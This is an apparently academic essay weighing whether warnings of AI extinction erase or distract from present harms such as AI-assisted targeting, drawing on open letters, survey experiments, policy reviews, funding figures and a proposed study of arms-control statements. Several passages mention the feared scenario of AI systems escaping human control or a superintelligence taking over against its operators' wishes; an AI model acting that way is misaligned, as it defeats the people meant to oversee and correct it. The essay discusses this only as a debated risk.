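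Defenders of extinction warnings can also respond that if it is wrong to decide people's fate without hearing them, future people have the strongest complaint, because nobody born in 2150 can address a conference in Geneva today. This argument works well for people who will exist in any case and may inherit a ruined world. It is more doubtful for people who would never exist because humanity had died out, since it is hard to say who has been wronged. Those who speak for future people also have unusual freedom, because the people they represent cannot correct them as landmine survivors could correct campaigners.

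### Blaming the software

Gebru and colleagues objected to the pause letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it treats software as having agency. Their summary, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" (DAIR is the research institute Gebru founded). In the full statement, they argue that builders, not their products, should answer for the results. Singh and Vale add that writers on existential risk present AI's development as beyond human control, which hides the investors and companies that drive it for profit.

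The wording of the best-known warning supports them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI" that doesn't mention companies. People would have built the feared systems and decided to run them, even if the danger lies, as the wording's defenders usually argue, in the systems acting against their operators' wishes. A warning that named those people would be no less alarming and more useful to a regulator. The pause letter went some way towards this by asking laboratories to stop.

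The complaint matters more for present weapons, because armies decide how to use them. Yet humanitarian campaigners also invite it, starting with the phrase "killer robots". In *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a submission for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Acheson (2025) asks whether a commander, a programmer or a developer should answer for civilian deaths, and warns that "we cannot lock up a machine". This is a serious argument for a ban, but if campaigners describe existing systems this way, they help officials who would like to blame a computer.

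According to the Israeli investigation that Acheson cites, the human check on Lavender's targets amounted to confirming that the person was male. Officers, and the commanders who let them, decided that this was enough. Those officers' names are more useful to a victim's family than a general claim that a machine chose the target.

### Who gets to speak

On 8 May 2023, sixteen women and non-binary experts published an open letter to journalists and policymakers about whose views on AI get heard. Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google the week before to warn about the technology, and was meeting politicians and company heads. According to Coding Rights' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers*, a CNN interviewer asked him about other whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru, and he replied that her concerns were not as "existential" as his. The signatories, who included Gebru, objected to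 "only wealthy white men" deciding which threats count as existential. They wrote that the risk is already existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of a biased border system.

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, had made a similar point about the pause letter. She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

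The open letter is good evidence that its signatories felt shut out, but it includes no count of whom journalists quote. Many of the signatories came from the Global South, as Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) notes, and some had gone into exile for criticising governments. The letter describes a "long, global history" of ignoring such people, so the neglect began well before Hinton's warning, although his warning may have made it worse. The signatories asked the media to widen their range of sources and did not ask Hinton to stop talking.

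Some people who study existential risk accept much of this. *Democratising Risk*, a study of their field, notes that philanthropists have given the field's institutions hundreds of millions of dollars, and asks how researchers can include people's diverse preferences and keep their own assumptions out of the analysis. The tribute *Nathan Sears* describes how a scholar of existential risk noticed in 2020 that his bibliographies consisted of "mostly white Anglo men like myself".

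A speaker's wealth or colour does not make a forecast false. Whether future AI systems might escape human control is partly a technical question, and surviving an air strike gives a person no special knowledge of it. But how much risk to accept, and for whose benefit, is not a technical matter. If the letter reports him correctly, Hinton confused these questions when he used a view about the scale of a danger to judge whose concerns mattered more.

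The strongest defence of the experts is that extinction would leave no survivors to testify, and no hospital records or photographs. Landmine campaigners could bring injured people to Oslo because a mine kills or maims a few people at a time and leaves witnesses. If governments waited for testimony before acting, they would never act against extinction, so someone other than survivors must make the case, using forecasts and tests of AI systems.

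This reply explains why survivors of the event are missing, but it does not show that the danger is real, since anyone who predicts an improbable doom could say the same. It also does not justify leaving out people who have experienced something similar on a smaller scale. The Red Cross used soldiers blinded by gas to help people imagine blinding by laser, and survivors of nuclear tests have spoken about nuclear war. Barakat, who lost an arm in a strike that software helped to set up, could not testify about superintelligence, but he could say what it was like to learn years later that a program had picked out his vehicle.

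People also go unheard when nobody mentions extinction. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit and humanitarian worker from Nigeria, wrote about autonomous weapons in August 2026 on the Red Cross's law and policy blog. He complained that voices from the Global South are "often discussed but barely listened to". He blames the major military powers, which for more than a decade have used the consensus rule in Geneva to block negotiations, and he never mentions extinction warnings. He recalls the First Matabele War of 1893, in which British forces used the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, against spears. He writes that technological superiority led to massacres and a century of domination rather than cleaner battles.

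His essay shows how little the two debates overlap. Gebru and colleagues, the sixteen signatories and Torres say that extinction warnings neglect people, but they write about AI or the future in general. Owuamanam and Acheson write about weapons and do not make that criticism. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also warns that autonomous weapons would harm marginalised groups most, and wants a treaty that addresses racism. Singh and Vale discuss the two subjects together, and Buolamwini does so briefly in an interview. The case that extinction talk erases the victims of AI weapons in particular therefore depends on few sources, and relies heavily on arguments about border controls, police software and working conditions.

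### Whose world would end?

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) start from colonial history in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, asking "Whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They examine popular books on human extinction and global catastrophe, and conclude that these are less concerned with the future in general than with securing "white futures". They contrast these with the futures that Black and Indigenous writers and other people of colour have imagined.

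Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, makes a related argument about climate change. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles, from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains. *Climate Change an Unprecedentedly Old Catastrophe* (Whyte 2019) explains that they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. Many people now dread that sort of upheaval as a coming disaster. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte quotes the scholar Larry Gross's statement that "Indians survived the apocalypse" and argues that stories about a future apocalypse can erase Indigenous peoples, who have already been through ecological collapse, forced removal and the loss of their institutions.

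Neither work is about AI, but the argument also applies there. A speaker who says that AI might bring the end of the world for the first time is ignoring peoples whose worlds ended long ago. That is a fair criticism of the speaker's account of history, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary, because past catastrophes do not make a future one less likely. If anything, the conquest of the Americas shows that people with superior technology can destroy whole societies.

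Gross's sentence also shows the main difference between human extinction and what Indigenous peoples suffered. Their losses were terrible, but their descendants can describe what happened, demand land back and write books about it. Human extinction would leave no descendants. The postcolonial argument therefore shows that the claim that AI could kill everyone is badly worded, but not that the warning is wrong.

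The objection is stronger against the wider idea of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, because someone has to decide which prospects matter. According to Singh and Vale, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the loss by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", which includes the ability to colonise other planets. By that measure, a future could count as a great success even if every Indigenous society had disappeared. Here the critics dispute what would count as a catastrophe, so changing a few words would not satisfy them.

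The dispute extends to remedies. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson proposed refuges that could help humanity survive a global disaster, and suggested including people experienced in hunting and gathering. Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a plan to exploit those people. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that they accuse him of a "racist slavery agenda", when anyone planning a long hike through remote country would hire an experienced guide. Hiring is the more natural reading of his proposal, and the charge of slavery goes too far. It is still reasonable to ask whether people planning such refuges would value hunter-gatherer communities for themselves or mainly for skills that others might need.

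Political theorists disagree about whether apocalyptic language is harmful in itself. *Apocalypse from Below* describes a long tradition of believing that it is, and places Mitchell and Chaudhury among environmental thinkers who fear that it produces authoritarian and discriminatory policies. But it also describes theorists who have recently defended the idea of the end of the world, and it focuses on how oppressed people use that idea. If they can use it for their own purposes, the harm depends on who speaks of the end of the world and what they propose to do about it.

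Whyte describes another way to talk about the future, in which people ask how past and future generations would judge what they do now. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant. Asking this question gives future people a part in the discussion, though they still cannot testify, and it does not treat the present as safe and the disaster as new. Whyte also criticises allies who cast themselves as the heroes who will save Indigenous peoples. The same criticism can be made of researchers who set out to save humanity and of humanitarian organisations that set out to save victims.

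### Harms that build up

Some writers try to settle the dispute by arguing that present harms are themselves existential risks. They make this argument in two ways, and the difference matters for victims.

Singh and Vale object that most people imagine existential risks as single blows, like an asteroid, and propose to include "existentially adverse outcomes" that come from many smaller causes acting on vulnerable societies. On this view, the destruction of one region's livelihoods could be existential for the people who live there. They also appeal to Bostrom's own definition, which counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They argue that this should cover a world that avoids a hostile superintelligence but suffers ecological collapse and widespread misery as a result.

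This is reasonable as a moral claim, but it makes the word less precise. Losing a job or an asylum claim can ruin a life without threatening humanity as a whole. The economic part of Singh and Vale's case also rests on a forecast. They feared that chatbots would take call-centre work in countries such as the Philippines and threaten people's survival. They cite a rise in how often bots were used, from less than 10 per cent of the time before the Covid pandemic to almost 25 per cent in 2021, but this does not show how many people lost their jobs.

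The other approach keeps the usual definition and looks for a causal path. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the concept of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, even if it would not cause one by itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, since it could lead governments to use nuclear or biological weapons. They trace similar paths from AI no more powerful than what existed in 2022. States that fear falling behind a rival may build autonomous weapons and neglect safety, which makes war more likely. AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens.

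*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions weaken economic and political institutions until another shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. If this kind of catastrophe is possible, people who document biased policing and people who fear extinction are studying different stages of the same process.

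Both works show that such a path is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Societies have recovered from wars, famines and dictatorships, so a convincing case would have to explain why AI's damage would last. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are careful to present their main claim as a hypothesis.

The causal argument also has a drawback for victims that its supporters seldom mention. If a wrongful killing deserves attention because it makes global collapse slightly more likely, then a killing with no such effect deserves less. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's death beside a parked car in Iraq almost certainly did not change humanity's chances of survival, but his family is still owed an apology and compensation. Appealing to accumulating harm may persuade someone who cares only about extinction to support limits on AI weapons, but it means ranking harms by their effect on the risk of extinction, which is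 what Torres complained about.

### Does the Global South have one position?

Singh and Vale, Acheson and Owuamanam all speak of harm to the Global South. The Palestinian delegation, itself from the Global South, raised a similar concern at a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, warning that AI-powered systems were likely "to be tested on populations of the Global South". Lavender is a concrete example of what the delegation warned about.

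According to *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Hoppenbrouwers, 2024), other governments in the Global South disagree about what to do. India says existing international law is enough, and it already uses AI in drone swarms. Turkey also opposes new law. China says it supports a ban, but defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that the ban would not cover the ones armies are likely to use. This lets China side with smaller states in its speeches without giving up anything it wants to build.

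Pakistan supports legal restrictions, but it told the Geneva talks in 2023 that humanitarian measures could not replace measures on security. It is funding military AI, and if there is no treaty, it would rather match India's than have none. Brazil and Mexico, farther from likely battlefields, have been more critical of the weapons. Hoppenbrouwers concludes that a state's rivals and neighbours explain its position better than its membership of the Global South does.

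This contradicts Acheson's claim that countries of the Global South "are not the ones developing or using" such weapons. Not all the reported cases involve rich countries attacking poor ones, either. The Kargu-2 that may have hunted soldiers in Libya was made in Turkey, which Hoppenbrouwers counts as part of the Global South. Autonomous drones have also reportedly killed people in Europe, near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia. The phrase describes the victims in Gaza, Iraq and Somalia well enough, but it does not reliably identify who builds the weapons or who dies from them.

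Most governments in the Global South want restrictions on autonomous weapons. Caribbean, Latin American and West African states have issued regional declarations in favour of a treaty. Owuamanam reports that the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and by 164 to 6 a year later, but he also writes that the Global South is "not a single voting bloc". Hoppenbrouwers reports that most of the states that opposed an earlier resolution in 2023 or abstained were in the Global South. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, called for a treaty in 2022 but has done little in the Geneva talks since. A Philippine diplomat told Hoppenbrouwers that its members disagreed.

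A government's presence at the talks is therefore a poor substitute for that of the people whom the weapons threaten. An Indian diplomat who opposes a treaty speaks for a state in the Global South, but not necessarily for villagers who might live under that state's drones. Victims also have allies outside their own region. In 2024 only one working paper at the Geneva talks mentioned the technology gap between rich and poor countries, and it came from six states of the Global North and four of the Global South.

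## Do extinction warnings reduce concern about present harm?

The distraction claim, unlike the erasure charge, can be true only if extinction warnings make people care less about present harm. Joy Buolamwini made the distraction claim in October 2023, arguing that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. The editors of the journal Nature had already told readers that summer to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* sets out to answer. More recently, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) says that debate about whether AI might escape human control pushes aside questions about who owns data and who profits. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also claims that the warnings divert funding and policy attention, but does not measure how much.

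Extinction warnings could distract from present harm in three ways. The public might worry less about it, the media and governments might give it less attention, or funders and regulators might spend less on it. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an international summit might ignore biased policing even while voters still object to it and foundations still fund research on it.

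### What members of the public worry about

The best evidence on individual concern comes from three survey experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 different people through Prolific, an online panel: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

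Researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

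Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Because this question combined whether AI would cause a problem with whether it could, the later studies also asked how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

Extinction headlines raised concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some differences will look meaningful by chance. The adjusted p-value allows for this, and researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance when that value is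 below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
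| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first passes the test. The one decrease, a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly misses the threshold and would have passed easily without the adjustment. The third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce this drop. The third study's published p-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points out of ten, so a slight effect on perceived impact remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

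People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that many were not picturing the death of everyone on Earth when they rated existential harm.

Hoes and Gilardi describe immediate risks as bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses. Their article does not mention military AI or harm to people abroad. This matters because an American who worries about losing a job to AI has a personal reason to keep worrying after reading about extinction, but no such reason to keep thinking about a family killed by an AI-assisted strike in Iraq. Concern for that family might therefore be easier to displace, though it might also be too low to fall much further, and the experiments cannot settle the question.

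They also measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, but the critics worry about years of headlines. Participants could also rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. Some participants ranked the risks as well, which comes closer to a real choice, but the article gives no figures for how the headlines changed the rankings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

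Psychologists have tested a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry and a new threat uses some of it up. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again during the Covid pandemic, in June 2020, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about the climate. Respondents even rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid.

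By contrast, *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that people saw less health risk in air pollution in 2022 than in 2018 and 2019. But the two surveys had different participants, and the first was done face to face and the second online, so the pandemic may not explain the whole difference.

Attention seems easier to displace than worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found that Twitter users discussed the climate less when Covid cases and deaths rose. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023) compared attention and worry using surveys, tweets and news coverage. It concluded that attention to threats may be finite, but found little evidence of a limit on worry. Covid and climate change are separate subjects, whereas an article about AI and extinction might lead readers on to other dangers of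 AI, as the small increases in the table suggest. Still, the pandemic research is a reason to look for distraction in news coverage and conference agendas, even if surveys of the public find none.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the argument as it applies to companies and governments. They reconstructed it from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews:

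1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to draft laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from that harm.

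The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction warnings cause it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but no evidence was found that extinction warnings caused the rise. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people. Even if warnings did increase investment, the money could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones.

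They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates and that their calls for self-regulation could be a distraction. But they think the executives' influence comes from wealth and power they already had, and they point out that tobacco and energy companies traditionally played down the dangers of their products. Their introduction also cites Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Evidently, a technology company can also use the distraction argument to resist rules on its future products.

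On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues see little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. They note that when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company withdrew the feature. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. Neither case is strong evidence of what companies tell lawmakers in private, where a company that has apologised for a faulty product may still prefer to discuss superintelligence.

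Their evidence on the fourth effect, legislation, is better. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In these cases, extinction warnings did not keep present harms out of law. But SB 1047 had passed the legislature, so lawmakers spent some time on it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the same bill as a sign of how much attention policymakers now give existential risk.

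Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention to one danger of AI may increase attention to others. They concede that warnings could cause "some" distraction. For example, a regulator mainly worried about bias might require companies to clean up their training data, while one mainly worried about extinction might consider that a waste of effort. They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

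That verdict is fair to the argument they reconstructed, but distraction could still happen in ways outside their four effects. For example, a diplomat responsible for both autonomous weapons and AI safety summits might have less time for autonomous weapons.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and has an interest in showing that such warnings do no damage. The other affiliations listed are the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, universities and a business school. These affiliations don't make the reasoning wrong, and readers can check each step, but they are a reason to look closely at the evidence. Much of it comes from one review of policies, web searches and grants, published in late 2023. That review's author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people who worry about extinction.

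### What governments and the media discuss

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the subjects governments discuss at influential meetings. Their examples are Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, a series of talks on rules for advanced AI. Opinion surveys cannot answer this complaint, because the officials who planned the summit could have given bias little time even if every voter in Britain cared about it.

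A review of 167 papers on large AI models sorted the dangers into fourteen categories. Bias and social prejudice came up in 71 papers (42.5 per cent), misinformation in about 45, and extreme or catastrophic risks in no more than five.

This measures only one side of the gap. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not count how many sessions or pages the governments devoted to each subject, so the size of the gap is unknown. The number of papers on a danger also does not show how serious it is, because researchers can measure bias in a chatbot now but cannot observe an extinction. The result is hard to apply to weapons because none of the fourteen categories is about military use. People killed in AI-assisted strikes are missing from both this map of documented harms and the extinction warnings.

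The summit's programme supports the complaint. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers had said they did not mean to minimise wider social harms, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing the summit to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution.

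The defence works better for bias in hiring, which a national regulator can deal with, than for weapons. When one country's software helps to select targets in another, no regulator in the second country can inspect it. By then, nine years of international talks on autonomous weapons at the CCW had produced no binding rules.

A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee named near-term security risks including cyber attacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. The same article argues that even a focus on immediate harms does not adequately capture what AI may do to people in the Global South. If so, removing extinction from the agenda would not by itself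 lead policymakers to consider those people.

News coverage gives less support to the idea that attention to extinction has displaced attention to other risks. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Social risks were the most common of their six categories, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content and effects on thinking. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones.

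Such rankings depend on how researchers define the categories. A later study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), combined environmental and socioeconomic risks into one category and found that the media emphasised it. English-language outlets also poorly represent what people read in much of the Global South. A low overall share could hide a few months in which extinction dominated the front pages. Still, it is hard to argue that journalists stopped reporting present harm when most of the harm they reported was present.

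AI researchers do not seem preoccupied with extinction either. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a survey that drew thousands of written answers, only 3 per cent said extinction worried them most.

The review from late 2023 compared Google searches in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge of extinction warnings in spring 2023 with searches in the months that followed. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, but searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by half a standard deviation, a moderate drop relative to their usual variation.

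The review's statistical model does not support the impression that extinction warnings distract from present harm. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about autonomous weapons rose by an estimated 0.1, with a plausible range from −0.16 to 0.30, so there was no clear connection. The model accounted for general interest in AI but not for events such as battles or UN meetings, which probably affect searches about weapons far more than searches about bias. Its author considered it weak evidence.

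### Where the money and effort go

Money is easier to count than attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* mentions that the Future of Life Institute received more than 600 million dollars for work on existential risk, a huge sum compared with the budget of any survivors' organisation. This diverted money from people already harmed only if the donor would otherwise have spent some of it on them, which is no easier to determine than where attention would otherwise have gone.

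Organisations that study present harm kept their main funders in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had granted Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

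These figures count against the prediction that funders would abandon present harms, at least in the first few months. Foundations plan grants long in advance, so a slower change could have come later. The warnings may even have helped, by making AI a more urgent subject for every funder. But none of these grants was for people injured by weapons. Humanitarian organisations, which help such people, have faced deep cuts since 2024. Warnings about AI seem unlikely to have caused those cuts.

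Some harms of AI may get little effort for reasons unrelated to extinction warnings. *Brainrot* (2026), which asks why companies and researchers neglect addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, suggests that companies work first on risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech. It also cites commercial incentives and how easy a harm is to identify. These explanations are untested, but they fit military AI well. Even without extinction warnings, few laws would oblige an army to disclose how its software chose a target, the companies that sell the software would still have no commercial reason to publicise its mistakes, and victims could seldom tell that it was involved.

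The deadlock over autonomous weapons at the CCW began years before the extinction warnings of 2023. This also counts against the idea that distraction by the warnings is the main cause of slow progress, though they may have made the deadlock worse.

Some former supporters of the distraction claim have given it up. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about it. He thought events had confirmed neither an effect on individual opinion nor one on the groups that lobby governments. In his view, people worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, starting with Biden's executive order, even though they were reluctant to work together. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's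 results with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, and treats the effect on agendas, funding and regulation as an open question.

### How to test for distraction in arms control

Almost all of this evidence concerns civilian AI. A direct test for weapons could begin by comparing the statements and working papers that states have submitted to the CCW since 2014. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) makes a broadly similar comparison of France, India, Japan and the United States.

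Researchers would divide each statement into passages and label each passage as being about people already harmed, predicted harm to civilians, mass destruction or nuclear escalation, human extinction, or something else. Two people would label every passage separately, without seeing its date or the state's name, and check how often they agreed. If extinction warnings distract diplomats, the share of text about people already harmed should fall as the share about extinction rises.

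A simple comparison of statements before and after 2023 would be misleading. The war in Gaza began in October 2023, less than a month before the British summit, and gave diplomats new reasons to talk about victims. The study would therefore need to compare states whose leaders took up the extinction warnings with states whose leaders did not. If *V* is the percentage of text about people already harmed, the estimated effect is

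(*V* after − *V* before) in the first group − (*V* after − *V* before) in the second.

Suppose the share rises from 10 to 11 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 15 per cent in the second. The formula gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the first group's share is four percentage points lower than the other states' behaviour would lead one to expect. A quick reading would miss this sign of distraction because both groups talk more about victims than they used to.

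The two groups would also have to be comparable. Britain hosted the summit on extinction risk, but it is also a military power with its own reasons to avoid discussing civilian deaths. If its share of text about victims was already falling before 2023, researchers using the formula would wrongly attribute the continued decline to the warnings. They should check the earlier trends and test whether the result depends on any one state. They should also record the length of statements, because a speaker can devote a smaller share of a longer speech to victims without saying any less about them. The share matters more when speaking time is fixed.

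The second half of the study would follow grants. Researchers would list the foundations and governments that paid for humanitarian disarmament or survivors' care before 2023, then check whether those that began funding work on extinction cut their older grants more than the others did. Interviews with the officials who made the decisions could help show whether cuts came from changed priorities or smaller budgets. Researchers would need to analyze money from new donors separately, since it might never have gone to victims.

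Researchers would also have to classify grants by project rather than by the organisation that made them. The Future of Life Institute warns of extinction, but it also paid for the film *Slaughterbots*, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. If researchers counted all the institute's spending as extinction-risk funding, they would wrongly treat the money for that film as a diversion from the campaign against autonomous weapons.

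## Does a named victim move people more than a threat to everyone?

Even if extinction warnings take no attention away from victims, they may win less support for limits on weapons than stories about named victims do. Many charities and campaigners assume that one person with a name and a face moves an audience more than any number of anonymous people. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect. A famous example is "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received more than $700,000 from the public, far more than most appeals for thousands of hungry children could expect to raise.

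### One child or three million

Some of the best-known evidence for the effect comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). Research assistants approached people sitting alone at a university in Pennsylvania and paid them five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then received an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Another gave only statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children.

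The first experiment had 121 participants, half of whom first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Without the lesson, people who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the statistics gave $1.17. With the lesson, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26, so it reduced gifts from people who read about Rokia but barely changed gifts from people who read the statistics.

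Another experiment, with 159 participants, added a letter that combined Rokia's story with the statistics. Participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading her story alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone and $1.43 after both. This suggests that campaigners may weaken their appeal if they show a survivor and then explain how many others there are, as the landmine campaign did.

Small and colleagues think that a single victim arouses sympathy and that calculation weakens it. In another experiment, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than those who had just answered questions about their feelings. The researchers also discuss a second explanation, that people respond to proportions. Ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of millions, and Rokia is the only member of her group, so helping her seems to solve the whole problem.

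The two explanations lead to different predictions about extinction warnings. A threat to 100 per cent of humanity should move people strongly if they respond to proportions, but very little if they need someone to sympathise with. Experiments on famine relief cannot show which prediction is right.

### Later attempts to find the effect

The two letters differed in more than the number of victims. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that Rokia's letter was about a child, told a story, had a picture and explained how the money would help. The other letter listed facts and included adults, with no picture or explanation of how a gift would help. Any of these differences could have affected how much people gave.

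Hart and colleagues therefore ran two experiments that made the appeals more alike. In the first, 924 Americans read about one poor mother, five mothers, millions of mothers, or millions with one as an example. In the second, 1,085 Americans read about Rokia or about "girls across the East African country of Kenya", in otherwise identical words. Some saw a photograph of a child, some a map and some no image. Participants reported their feelings, how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate, whether they would volunteer and whether they supported government aid. Neither the number of victims nor the photograph made a significant difference to any of these answers.

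These experiments could have missed a very small effect. A meta-analysis that Hart and colleagues cite combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help, or a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Gifts in the first Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of roughly $2, so an effect of this size would have raised the average gift by about 20 cents, while the experiment found an increase of $1.66. The average correlation was 0.10 in studies that identified one person, and studies that identified a group showed no sign of a benefit.

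Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, then repeated the Rokia research in a preregistered study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They found no support for the effect. Their best estimate was that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with a plausible range of up to 0.3 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in the original experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and classes it as failed.

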